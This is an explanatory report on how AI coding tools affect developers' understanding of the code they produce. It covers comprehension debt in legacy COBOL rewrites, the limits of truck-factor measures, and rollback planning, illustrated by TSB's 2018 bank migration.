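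### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Participants | AI tool | What people had to understand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | 35, from students to professionals | Chat | A method they had just produced | 21.7% less time per fault in code written without AI |
| Martin-Lopez and colleagues | 69, including 14 professionals | Any | Code they had just produced | Median score 87.5% with AI, 100% without |
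| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students | Agent or limited chatbot | A website they had just produced | About 67% with the agent, 84% with the chatbot |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | Chat | A library new to them | 4.15 points lower out of 27 with AI |
| Qiao and colleagues | 15 graduate students | Copilot | An existing application | 48% with AI, 52% without, not significant |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 students | Chat | An existing application and their changes to it | No major difference |

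In every experiment that asked people about code they had just produced, those who relied more on AI understood the code less. The two experiments that found no clear difference used existing applications, written mostly by other people. Adding one feature may teach a person little about the rest of a program, with or without AI. Qiao's students got only about half the points even when they worked alone, so they had less understanding to lose.

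Those two experiments were also the smallest. If AI reduced comprehension by as much as Shen and Tamkin found, an experiment with 21 people in two groups would detect it only about a third of the time. The lack of a clear difference is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't harm people's understanding of existing programs.

The type of tool probably matters too. Balepur and colleagues found a large gap even though their comparison group had some AI help. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more than the chat they tested, because an agent requires even less from the person using it. No experiment here gave similar people the same task with a chat, with an agent and with no AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the agent.

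### Checking the code or delegating the work

People who used the same AI tool often ended up with very different levels of understanding. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they had used the chat:

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
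| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The people who delegated everything finished only a few minutes before those who learned much more. The slowest approach also led to the lowest scores, because people kept sending errors back to the AI without working out the cause. These groups are tiny, though, and the best result comes from only two people.

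Qiao's students with higher comprehension scores kept going back to inspect what they had written. They switched from writing code to viewing code an average of 10.8 times per session, compared with 2.3 times for the others. They also spent 8 percent of their time reading Copilot's replies, compared with 24 percent for the students who understood less. Reading the AI's output is therefore not enough, and people probably learn more when they compare the new code with the program around it and correct it themselves.

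Extra effort alone doesn't help either. Some of Shen and Tamkin's participants retyped the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it. They took longer but did no better on the quiz.

Balepur and colleagues similarly found that students who accepted an agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78 percent on the comprehension questions, compared with 62 percent for those who accepted them automatically by sending another prompt. Both groups scored below the chatbot users' average of about 84 percent. Unlike in Shen and Tamkin's study, asking for explanations did not clearly help. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code scored 64 percent, about the same as students who pasted in the task description.

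None of these researchers randomly assigned people to check the code or delegate. Better programmers may both check more and understand more. In the agent experiment, the students who reviewed each file had also done better on a programming quiz beforehand. An organization that orders its staff to inspect every change might therefore gain less than these comparisons suggest, especially if people click through the files just to comply.

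Many developers appear to accept code they don't understand. In a survey of 116 professional developers in Bangladesh, 93.1 percent agreed that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*). The survey doesn't show how often this happened or whether anyone later needed the explanation. Developers who read the code carefully reported accepting fewer faulty changes.

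### What this means for a legacy rewrite

All these experiments used new code or fairly small programs, and participants produced or changed the code shortly before the test. A legacy rewrite replaces a large program that its current owners may never have written. For them, the fairest comparison is often between AI-assisted code and code they have never seen. Participants found faults about twice as fast in a method they had produced with AI as in an unfamiliar one. An organization that barely understands its COBOL could therefore understand its system better after a rewrite.

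This would require staff to work on the new code about as closely as the participants did. The participants wrote prompts, ran the result and corrected it one method at a time. IBM's procedure comes fairly close, since a developer looks at each COBOL paragraph and approves its translation. If agents translate the whole program and people read only samples, no one will have seen most of the new code.

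Suppose a benefits agency runs a million lines of COBOL and its staff understand 100,000 of them well enough to change them. If the staff understand 300,000 lines that well after a rewrite of the same length, the agency's comprehension debt has fallen from 900,000 lines to 700,000. If they understand only 20,000, it has grown to 980,000, even if every test passes. The agency can also suffer a serious loss when the total falls, because the 100,000 lines its staff used to understand may have been the ones that changed most often.

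Staff who know the old system well have more understanding to lose when AI rewrites it. None of these experiments tested whether such staff could find a familiar step in translated code, or whether it would be easier to find if the translation kept the original structure instead of reorganizing it. Alakmeh's task came closest to a migration, but it involved replacing one outside service in a modern web application, and a guide pointed participants to the relevant files.

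Familiar conventions may help people understand code they did not write. In the Bangladeshi study, Latif and colleagues found that developers' understanding of code depended on whether they had written it or it followed their team's conventions, not on their seniority. An organization could have agents follow the conventions its Java programmers already use. This would probably help the programmers navigate the code, but it would not explain why a pension rule exists.

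A direct test would give the same maintainers similar problems in the old program and in its replacement, several months after the rewrite. Researchers would also need to record what each person did during the rewrite, since someone who corrected hundreds of translations will probably know more about the new code than someone who approved them in bulk. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) offers a method for part of this, linking developers' prompts and screen recordings to their later explanations and scoring their understanding of the finished code separately from their understanding of how it was produced.

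## How does a team lose knowledge of its system, and can the loss be measured?

A team's knowledge of its system is spread across its members. On a pension system, one programmer might know how survivors' benefits are calculated, another might know the nightly jobs, and someone in the legal department might remember why a rule changed in 1994. The team can change the system safely without any one person understanding all of it, if its members know enough between them and know whom to ask. Testing programmers individually can't show whether the team still has this knowledge.

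### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, published in March 2026, Storey distinguishes three problems that make software hard to change. Technical debt is a problem in the code, cognitive debt is a team's loss of shared understanding, and intent debt is a lack of records that explain the system's goals, limits and design decisions. A pension agency could have all three:

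| Debt | Where the problem is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Code | The retirement age appears in 40 separate places |
| Cognitive | People | Nobody knows which of these places affect widows and widowers |
| Intent | Records | No document explains why one of them uses 63 instead of 65 |

Each debt can make the others worse. Without records, newcomers misunderstand the system and make poor changes, which make the code even harder to understand. AI may reduce technical debt while increasing the other two. For example, an agent could replace the 40 copies of the retirement age with a single setting but also remove the unexplained exception.

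Programmers can clean up bad code years later, but they may never recover the reason for a decision. Owners of legacy systems often have a lot of intent debt before they use AI. A rewrite could even reduce that debt, because someone has to decide what to do with each strange rule and can write down what they decided.

Storey illustrates cognitive debt with a student team from an entrepreneurship course. By week seven or eight, the students could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code at first, but it turned out nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. This is one teacher's account of one team, without a comparison to teams that used less AI. Inexperienced teams also got stuck like this before AI.

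### How shared understanding erodes

Much of the evidence comes from developers' accounts. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews what practitioners had published online about AI and the loss of understanding. The researchers found 135 candidate sources through Google, LinkedIn, Reddit and other sites. They kept 76 after screening them for relevance and scoring them on criteria such as the author's expertise and the evidence offered. These included 58 articles by practitioners and 11 by companies.

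These accounts show how developers think understanding is lost, but not how often it happens. The search terms included "cognitive debt" and "lack of understanding", so the results probably overrepresent people who were already worried. The number of articles peaked in March 2026, a month after Storey, a co-author of the review, published a blog post on the subject. Tavantzis and colleagues excluded articles that merely repeated Storey's argument. They chose not to report how many sources supported each claim, because the sample can't show how common a problem is.

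In these accounts, the loss often starts when a developer accepts working code without being able to explain it. The code passes its tests, so nobody notices the gap in understanding until someone has to change the code or repair it during a failure. One practitioner says a ten-minute fix becomes "a four-hour forensic investigation" when no one understands the system.

Code review can make up for some of this, because a second person reads the change and can ask about it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how review changed at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. It covers 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 percent of changes as AI-authored.

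| Share of proposed changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed the change | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, so individual reviewers may have learned as much as before. But the team as a whole discussed a much smaller share of its new code.

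The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues did not test what anyone understood, and a loss of knowledge might not cause trouble until an expert leaves. The company's oldest code dates only from 2012, so an organization with 40-year-old COBOL may have a different experience.

Weak review matters more when people leave. Colleagues who have discussed an expert's changes for years can often take over the expert's work, but they can't if they only clicked "approve". A departing engineer may also leave notes and old messages. But one practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues notes that the information an agent gathers during a coding session is lost when the session ends. The team has to save the useful parts before then.

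Some teams know they aren't keeping up with changes to their code and carry on anyway. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people at 12 organizations between February and May 2026 and then surveyed 80 others. All of them build AI agents for software engineering, and most of the interviewees worked at large technology companies. One participant said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. Another said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code", but felt they had to keep going.

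When this code failed, some developers asked an agent to fix it and reran the tests. In the survey, 53.9 percent rated this practice effective, the lowest figure of the 12 practices studied. It may fix the immediate problem, but developers learn little from a repair they don't study and will probably need the agent again next time. Tavantzis and colleagues suspect that lost understanding and reliance on AI reinforce each other, but say researchers have yet to investigate this.

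Some developers think people no longer need to understand the code in detail. One of Lyu's interviewees compared AI to compilers, whose output programmers distrusted at first and now rarely check. They would keep the specifications, tests and tools needed to generate the program again, and replace the code when necessary. In the survey, 67.1 percent rated this approach effective. It could work for a system with complete specifications, but most owners of legacy systems don't have them, and somebody would still need to know whether the specifications were right.

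Newcomers may also cope with AI-assisted code better than these accounts suggest. In a controlled experiment cited by He and colleagues, developers who took over code that others had written with AI had no measurable extra difficulty changing it.

### Calculating the truck factor

The truck factor is a common measure of how much a project depends on a few people. It is the number of people who would have to leave (or, as in the name, be hit by a truck) before more than half of the project's files had no expert.

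Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, calculate it from the saved history of the code. They give each developer a score for each file:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 (if the developer created the file) + 0.164 × the developer's changes − 0.321 × ln(1 + other people's changes)

A developer counts as an expert on a file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75 percent of the highest score for that file. The program then removes the developer who is an expert on the most files, checks how many files still have an expert, and repeats this until fewer than half do.

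Suppose a system has ten files with one expert each. A is the expert on five, B on three and C on two:

| Person removed | Files that still have an expert | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | Continue |
| A | 5 | Continue, because exactly half still have one |
| B | 2 | Stop |

The program removed two people, so the truck factor is 2. Avelino and colleagues calculated a truck factor of 1 or 2 for 65 percent of 133 popular open-source projects.

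They also asked the projects' developers whether losing these people would cause trouble. In 53 percent of the projects with a clear answer, the developers agreed at least partly. Some projects had already lost their main author. PocketHub, an app for using GitHub on a phone, became almost inactive. The software installer homebrew-cask carried on without trouble, and one of its developers credited thorough documentation and people who were ready to teach newcomers.

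So the truck factor was only a rough guide even when people wrote all the code. It also depends heavily on which files the program counts. Homebrew, a related installer, had a truck factor of 250 when the researchers included its thousands of installation recipes and 2 when they didn't.

The calculation is even less reliable for legacy systems. It doesn't account for whether the experts still work at the organization, so it can include people who retired years ago. If an organization moved its COBOL into a modern version-control system in 2015, the records may list whoever copied the files as their creator. Whatever the truck factor is, it's possible that nobody on the current staff understands the system.

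### Why the truck factor fails after an AI rewrite

Now suppose engineer D commits an AI translation of all ten files from COBOL to Java. The Java files are new, so D counts as the creator of each one and gets a score of 3.293 + 1.098 + 0.164 = 4.555. Nobody else has a score, so the truck factor falls to 1 and D appears in the records as the expert on every file.

D may not have read a single line of the translation. A, B and C may have spent weeks checking it, but they don't count as experts because they didn't commit any of it.

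The truck factor can also make the team look safer than it is. Suppose ten engineers each commit one of ten AI-written files, and each is counted as the expert on that file. Six of them would have to leave before fewer than half the files had an expert, so the truck factor is 6 even if none of the ten understands the code.

If the rewrite keeps the old file names, the mistake goes the other way. Say A created a file and has changed it 20 times, and D then replaces the entire contents with AI-written code in one commit. A scores about 7.4 and D about 2.5, because the formula counts changes and not their size. By this measure, A is still the only expert on the file, even though A may never have seen the new code.

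Wheeler (2026) argues in *The Substrate Collapse* that no adjustment can fix such measures. They are based on the assumption that people understand the code they wrote, which was reasonable when someone had to write it by hand. A person who commits AI-written code may understand all of it, some of it or none, and the records can look the same in each case. Wheeler says that giving less weight to hasty approvals or lines labelled as AI-written wouldn't help, because the records contain no information about what anyone understood.

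Wheeler is right that the truck factor can now be badly misleading, but goes too far in claiming that authorship records are no longer evidence of understanding. A programmer who works through one method with a chatbot, testing and correcting the result, will probably learn something about that method, so the record of that work is still some evidence. The record of someone who committed a million lines from a team of agents is much weaker evidence.

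Wheeler has no new data but proposes a test. If Wheeler's argument is correct, the truck factor of a system with a lot of AI-written code will not predict how quickly its team can resolve unfamiliar failures, but a good measure of understanding will. Wheeler says nobody can run this test until such a measure exists, but researchers could already use companies' records of past failures to check the prediction about truck factors.

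Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, simulated what would happen if the calculation gave developers less credit for AI-written code. They used a newer formula, which counts the lines a developer has added. To estimate how much code came from AI, they examined 1,672 cases in which developers had linked to a ChatGPT conversation in their code. The average share of copied code was 39 percent.

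They then recalculated the truck factors of 24 popular projects after deducting 39 percent of each developer's added lines in a random selection of files. They did this for 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent of the files, for 120 results in total. The truck factor fell in 86, rose in one and stayed the same in 33. Most changes were small, with a median fall of two people. For Microsoft's code editor VS Code, it fell from 18 to 16 when the deduction applied to half the files.

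The declines are small partly because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of lines. Deducting 39 percent of a large number of lines lowers a developer's score by about 0.23 × ln(1/0.61) = 0.11, compared with an average score of about 2.8. Even deducting 99 percent would lower it by only about 1.1. This supports Wheeler's doubts about adjusting the old measures, at least for this formula. Cury and Avelino assumed that people learn less from copied lines, so the simulation doesn't measure what the developers understood.

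### Testing understanding directly

A more direct approach is to ask people to explain or repair the system. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), a review of research on teaching, recommends exercises such as explaining a component, finding a fault while an examiner watches, and making a change some time after the original work with AI. Teachers could score the explanations or count the faults that students find. The review describes this as a research agenda, not yet a validated measure.

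Wheeler says that validated tests exist for individuals reading short pieces of code, but none exist for a whole team and its system. People can also memorize a good explanation without understanding it. A repair exercise is harder to fake, but it covers only the part of the system that contains the fault.

Practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues suggest other signs, such as slower recovery from failures or more changes that go wrong. One recommends a quarterly audit in which two engineers explain each frequently changed file that AI wrote. Another would track the share of the system's rules that nobody can give a reason for, which would suit a legacy system well. None of these has been validated as a measure of a team's understanding.

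A pension agency could still make a rough comparison by planting similar faults in copies of its old and new systems and measuring how long its staff take to find them without AI. It should test staff on the old system before the rewrite, so that it has a baseline for the later test on the new one.

The agency would need many faults in each round, because with only 20, a fall from 12 found to 8 could easily be due to chance. It should also not use the results to judge individuals. Tavantzis and colleagues recommend measuring understanding only at team level, because people who fear a bad score may hide what they don't know.

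### Remedies, tested and untested

The best-tested remedy is to make people explain AI-written code before they can use it. Sankaranarayanan (2026) tried this in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* with 78 students and recent graduates of programming courses. They had up to 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing university courses. One group worked without AI, another used AI freely, and the third had to pass a check before adding each block of AI-written code.

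In the check, participants had to explain why the code worked. A second AI model scored each explanation from 1 to 5. If the score was below 3, the model asked guiding questions and let the participant try again. It was not enough to say that the code sends a course number to the database and then changes the screen, but it was enough to explain that the program waits for the database to confirm so that the screen doesn't show something false.

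Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI for everyone and added a bug to each application. The program no longer waited for confirmation that a student had enrolled, so a course could appear on the screen and then vanish when the student reloaded the page. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the bug.

| | No AI | Free use of AI | AI with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average building time | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
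| Average score for the application | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Repaired the fault | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

Participants who explained the code took about a third longer than those who used AI freely, but they were still faster than the group without AI and almost as good at the repair. The two AI groups differed by 38 percentage points, but the groups were small and the size of the benefit is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 14 to 63.

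The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit, because the check covered the same part of the program as the planted fault. Participants had to explain how their code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the data the program keeps while it runs, so those who passed had already practised explaining the mechanism they later had to repair. They also attempted the repair straight after building the application, so the results don't show how much they would remember months later.

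At work, people could get around such a check by asking another AI model to write the explanation. Even in the experiment, many participants first tried repeating their prompt or the names in the code, and these attempts made up 62 percent of rejected explanations. A voluntary version may work for motivated people. One student in Ahmad's *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) described rewriting AI-written code and making sure they understood it before using it, but this self-report does not test the method.

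Practitioners also recommend keeping changes small enough to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which 64.9 percent of respondents said they put off reviewing AI-written changes with vague descriptions, and 51.0 percent said they put off very large changes that weren't divided into clear parts. These answers show what reviewers prefer, but not whether smaller changes help them understand the system.

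Dividing a rewrite into small changes leaves the same total amount of code to read. If a person can carefully read 300 lines an hour for four hours a day, ten people would need about four months to read a million lines once. Agents could write that much in days. An organization that can't spare four months has to choose which parts its staff will study, and should probably start with payment calculations, rules that change every year, and the steps for recovering from a failure.

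Keeping design records is the most popular advice, and the records may also help auditors. A good record includes what the team decided, why, and which alternatives it rejected. When Avelino and colleagues asked developers what would lessen the impact of losing a project's main authors, 36 answers mentioned documentation, more than twice as many as any other practice. But the compiler team in Naur's example misjudged the design despite having good documents. Tavantzis and colleagues call for research on whether access to such records helps people understand AI-written software.

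The person who made a decision should write the record of it, or at least correct it. An AI model can produce a convincing explanation of a pension rule from the code alone, even if the real reason was a court case the code doesn't mention. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* warns that automatic documentation can also make a team appear to understand a system when it doesn't. Storey also suggests working in pairs and holding sessions in which developers explain code they did not write. These practices would give staff a reason to study the new system while colleagues who knew the old one are still there to correct them, but nobody has yet tested the practices on a legacy rewrite.

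## Until when can a rewritten system be rolled back?

When a new system fails and nobody understands it well enough to repair it quickly, the obvious remedy is to go back to the old one. An organization with a lot of comprehension debt therefore has the most reason to keep rollback possible. Besides keeping the old code, it needs the old system to run, hold correct data and have people to operate it, and it loses these things at different times.

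### What a rollback needs

| What the organization needs | What takes it away | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The old source code | Deletion or a lost archive | Indefinitely in version control |
| A working copy of the old program | Expired certificates, missed updates, changes in connected systems | Weeks or months without upkeep |
| Correct data in the old format | New transactions, and later the first record that the old format can't hold | Hours, unless someone keeps the data up to date |
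| No commitments that only the new system can meet | New products, new file formats agreed with partners | Until the first such commitment |
| Machines, licences and staff | The end of a contract, retirements | Often until a date known in advance |

Rolling back is easy only until one of these runs out. A bank needs all five, but Bun's users need only the first two, so they can still install its last Zig release.

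New data can prevent a rollback even if nobody decides to rule one out. In the Google migration that Ziftci and colleagues describe, the first ID above the old 32-bit limit would be too big for the old code to handle, even if engineers restored every line.

Commitments are harder to undo because they involve people outside the organization. Restoring the old software doesn't bring back a payment that the new system has sent, and the old system may send the money again unless someone records that payment in it. If another bank has changed its software to accept a new file format, it has to change back too.

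### Replacing one function at a time

An organization can make rollback easier by moving less at once. One common way to do this is the strangler fig pattern. Fowler (2024), in *Strangler Fig*, traces the name to vines he saw in Queensland in 2001, which grow around a host tree and may outlive it. Microsoft's *Strangler Fig pattern* sets out the steps, which might look like this at a bank:

1. Programmers put a routing layer between the customers and the old system. At first it sends nearly every request to the old system.
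2. They build a new version of one function, such as changing an address, and route only those requests to it.
3. If the new function fails, an operator changes the routing rule back. If it works, the team moves on to the next function.
4. When nothing depends on the old system any more, the bank switches it off and usually removes the routing layer.

The data can move in stages too. At first, the new code reads and writes the old database, so rolling back requires no data conversion. The team then creates a new database, copies the existing data into it, and has the new code write every change to both databases while still reading from the old one. Finally, the team switches all reads and writes to the new database. The old one then goes out of date unless the team keeps updating it.

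Fowler says old systems rarely have clean places to divide them, so programmers have to create some. They also have to write temporary code to connect the old and new parts. Fowler believes the lower risk and earlier benefits are worth the extra work, but he argues from experience and gives no figures. The routing layer can also become a bottleneck, or fail and cut customers off from both systems.

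A gradual replacement may also never finish. Cartwright (2024) warns in *Patterns of Legacy Displacement* that organizations often fall into a cycle of half-completed replacements. A bank that stops halfway has to maintain two systems and the code that connects them.

The pattern doesn't work if the team can't intercept requests, as with COBOL batch jobs connected only through files. The team can still replace one job at a time if the new job writes exactly the same file as the old one. An operator can then roll back by editing the nightly script.

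A routing layer can also divide the migration by customer instead of by function. A bank with five million customers might move its staff first, then 50,000 customers, then 500,000. If the new system miscalculates interest for the 50,000, the bank has to correct only 1 percent of its accounts and return them to the old system.

In exchange, the bank has to run both systems for longer and handle payments between customers on different systems. Joint accounts complicate the choice of whom to move, because their owners have to move together. A small release is also less likely to reveal a lack of capacity than to reveal wrong calculations, since a system that works well for 50,000 people may fail with five million.

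### Keeping the old data up to date

After cutover, a bank can keep the old data current in several ways:

| Method | How far the old data lags behind | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write every change to both databases | Seconds or less | Slower processing, and repairs when only one write succeeds |
| Copy changes back every night | Up to a day | Software to convert new records into the old format |
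| Run the old system on the same inputs | Up to a day for batch jobs | The full cost of operating the old system |

When the bank writes to both databases, one write can succeed while the other fails. If a customer with $1,000 withdraws $100, the new database may then show $900 and the old one $1,000. The bank can require that either both writes succeed or neither does, but then a fault in the old database stops the new system as well. Or it can queue failed writes and retry them. Each transaction then needs a unique number, so that a retry doesn't deduct the $100 twice.

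Copying data back at night doesn't slow down customers' transactions, but it requires a backward conversion. Call the conversion from old to new *f* and the one from new to old *g*. Before cutover, the team can convert every old record *x* to the new format and back, and check that

*g*(*f*(*x*)) = *x*.

A computer can check every one of five million accounts, but this test covers only records that came from the old system. The COBOL record described at the beginning allows 30 characters for a customer's name. If the new system allows 60, a customer who joins after cutover can have a 34-character name, and the backward conversion will cut off the last four characters.

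The bank can detect this by also testing every new record *y* in the other direction:

*f*(*g*(*y*)) = *y*.

Any record that fails would lose information in a rollback. Running this test every night gives the bank a list of the accounts it can no longer return intact. A few shortened names are a nuisance, but if the list suddenly grew by several thousand accounts, managers would know that the bank was losing its ability to roll back.

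The last method is a reversed parallel run, in which the new system's results count but the old system keeps processing the same work. The bank doesn't have to convert finished records back, and it sees every day that the old system still works. With the other methods, the bank has to test that separately, ideally by rehearsing a full return. The old system can process the same inputs only until customers ask for something it has never offered.

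### A bank's way back on day 1, day 30 and day 200

Suppose a bank moves everything to the rewritten system on day 0 and then processes 200,000 transactions a day. It keeps a complete copy of the old data from the cutover but doesn't update it. Software can convert 99.9 percent of the new transactions into the old format, and a person needs ten minutes to convert each of the others. The old system takes four hours to process one day's transactions.

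On day 1, the bank can return as follows:

1. It stops accepting transactions on the new system.
2. It loads the copy of the old data.
3. It converts the 200,000 transactions and runs them through the old system in their original order. Outgoing payments and letters stay switched off, because the new system has already sent them.
4. It compares the resulting balances with those in the new system and investigates the differences.
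5. It sends customers back to the old system.

Staff have to convert 200 transactions by hand. This takes about 33 hours of work, so five people can finish in a day. That is unpleasant but manageable, provided someone wrote and tested the conversion software before cutover.

By day 30, six million transactions have accumulated. Staff have to convert 6,000 of them by hand, which takes 1,000 hours, or a week's work for 25 people. The old system can process six days' transactions in a day, but another day's transactions arrive in the meantime, so it catches up by five days per day and needs 30/5 = 6 days. During that time, the bank has to keep using the system it wants to leave. If it had copied its data back every night, the job would be about as large as on day 1.

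Nightly copies can't preserve data that the old system has no place to store. Suppose that on day 20 the bank launched a savings account that customers can divide into several pots, each with its own interest rate, and 5,000 customers have opened one. The old record has room for only one balance and one rate per account. The bank could add the pots together, but then it wouldn't know how much interest to pay.

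The bank could leave these 5,000 customers on the new system and return everyone else to the old one, but the 5,000 would still have the problem that caused the rollback. It could instead pay each of them their highest rate on the whole balance, if the contracts and the law allow it. With an average balance of $8,000 and an average increase of one percentage point, this would cost $400,000 a year. It could also widen the old record, but that would mean changing many programs just when the bank is relying on the old system to be stable.

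It would have been much cheaper to delay the new account until the bank was confident it wouldn't roll back. In this example, the code, the machines and the staff are all still there on day 30, but launching the account meant the bank could no longer roll back easily. The people who approved the launch may not have known this.

If the mainframe contract ends on day 180, the bank is in a much worse position on day 200:

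| | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions to return | 200,000 | 6 million | 40 million |
| Transactions to convert by hand | 200 | 6,000 | 40,000 |
| Time for the old system to catch up | 4 hours | 6 days | 40 days, once it has a machine |
| Old records can hold every product | Yes | No | No |
| Machines, licences and operators | In place | In place | Gone |

The bank still has the source code and a backup of the old data. But it would have to rent a suitable machine, buy licences, find operators and reconnect the old system to its partners. It would also have to add every rule change from the past 200 days, such as a new tax rate. This would amount to a second migration, starting from the failed new system.

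The bank could have extended the contract. Suppose an extension costs $1 million a month and a rollback would save $100 million in a serious failure. The extension is worth paying for as long as the chance of needing a rollback that month, and being able to carry it out, is above 1 percent. That chance should fall with each trouble-free month, but not evenly. A bank that switches to the new system in February won't have used it for a year-end by November, so ending the contract then would save money but remove the option to roll back just before one of the hardest tests.

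### TSB's migration in April 2018

In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved most of its operations and data for 5.2 million customers to a new platform over a weekend. It had no practical way to return to the old one. The project did not involve an AI rewrite, but the reasons it could not go back would also apply to one.

TSB had separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still rented Lloyds' IT platform. Its contract allowed this until 2024. To leave the platform, TSB could either choose a carve-out, in which another supplier would run a copy of it for TSB, or migrate to a different platform. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and expected to save about £160 million a year by moving TSB to a British version of Sabadell's own platform.

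The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks' safety, later investigated. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2022), TSB's board saw the danger early. The minutes of its December 2015 meeting record that TSB must not give up the carve-out and then find that the migration was unworkable. These events followed in 2018:

| Date | What happened | Effect on the way back |
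|---|---|---|
| 10 April | The board approved a formal notice to Lloyds that TSB would leave by migration | TSB gave up the carve-out, which it could otherwise have kept until 31 March 2019 |
| 17 April | TSB received the final report on its performance tests | None |
| 20–22 April | TSB moved its customers' data | Only a very short time remained to stop Lloyds disabling the old platform |
| 22 April, evening | The new services opened and problems appeared at once | The PRA considered a return "essentially impossible" |

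TSB therefore gave up the carve-out a week before it had its final test results. Lloyds owned the old platform and employed the people who ran it, so TSB's ability to roll back depended on a contract as well as on technology.

The failure began within an hour, according to the *Final Notice* (2022) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how banks treat customers. TSB opened internet banking by 6 p.m. on Sunday, then shut it and the mobile app at 7 p.m. because some customers could see other people's accounts. It reopened both at 2 a.m., but on Monday only about 10 percent of attempts to log in to internet banking succeeded. Customers then phoned or went to branches, where other systems were failing. Callers who reached the automated menu waited about 90 minutes, and 70 percent of them gave up.

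Yet the data had arrived safely. TSB's chief executive, Paul Pester, told MPs that the bank had moved 1.3 billion records and that the balances matched to the penny (Treasury Committee, *Service Disruption at TSB*, 2018). Checking that balances match is the most obvious test of a migration, but a bank can pass it and still be unable to serve its customers.

TSB (2019) attributes much of the disruption to its two new data centres, which had different settings in some areas even though TSB had specified that they be identical. Before the migration, TSB had dropped a test of its digital services with both centres running together. The FCA thinks this test would probably have found the fault that made internet and mobile banking unavailable.

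TSB commissioned a review from the law firm Slaughter and May, which criticized the decision to move nearly everything at once. As quoted in Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown*, the reviewers called this the "fastest, cheapest and least complex way to proceed" but concluded TSB had not thought enough about the risks. They also said managers should have shown the board a full range of alternatives.

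TSB disagreed with parts of the review and said that it had migrated in stages. It had moved cash machines, card payments and the mobile app first, but it still moved most of its customer data in one weekend. It had also tested the platform with more than 1,600 employees, but that pilot was equivalent to only about one in 3,000 customers and couldn't show what would happen when the rest were moved.

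According to the PRA, TSB made this choice partly because a staged migration would have been costly and difficult to run across two providers' platforms. TSB also believed that Lloyds would resist a staged migration, and that customers would no longer see all their products in one place if TSB moved one product at a time. Moving each customer's accounts together might have avoided that last problem, though joint accounts would still have linked customers to one another.

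IBM, which TSB called in to help, described a different approach in its report. For another financial organization, IBM had carried out several trial migrations, rolled them back and fixed the problems before the launch, which gave the organization practice in both migrating and rolling back. The organization then opened the new platform to project members, staff and selected customers before everyone else.

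An organization that can't roll back needs to be better prepared to repair the new system. TSB's crisis exercises assumed that staff would resolve incidents within a few days, and its written instructions covered only the first 48 hours. The FCA found that TSB did not return to normal until 10 December, 232 days after cutover. By the following April, TSB had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown* (Lunn, 2019) reported total costs of £330 million. In 2022, the two regulators fined TSB a further £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England.

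Even with the Lloyds platform still running, returning to it would have quickly become difficult. TSB processed more than two million debit card transactions a day, ten times as many transactions as the bank in the example above. It would have had a few hours of activity to transfer back on Sunday evening, but more than ten million card payments by the end of the week, along with whatever errors the new system had introduced.

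### How AI changes the way back

Programmers have long advised against rewriting a large system from scratch. Willison (2026) cites Joel Spolsky's 2000 essay on the subject and argues that coding agents change the calculation. Agents do make code much cheaper to write, but the irreversible steps at TSB were a contractual notice and a weekend's data transfer, and faster programming would not have made either easier to undo.

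Faster rewriting may even tempt organizations to shorten the period when they run the old and new systems together. If a rewrite used to take 24 months, followed by six months of running both systems, the overlap was a fifth of the project. If AI cuts the rewrite to two months, the same overlap is three-quarters of the project, and managers will look there for savings. But the new system still has to get through a month-end and a year-end, and those dates are fixed however quickly the code is written.

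AI also makes it easier to change many programs at once. If a bank replaces 20 programs in a weekend and payments fail, it may not know which old program to restore. It may also be unable to restore just one, because the new programs may depend on one another's files. If the bank replaces one program a week, it can start by restoring the old version of the one it replaced most recently.

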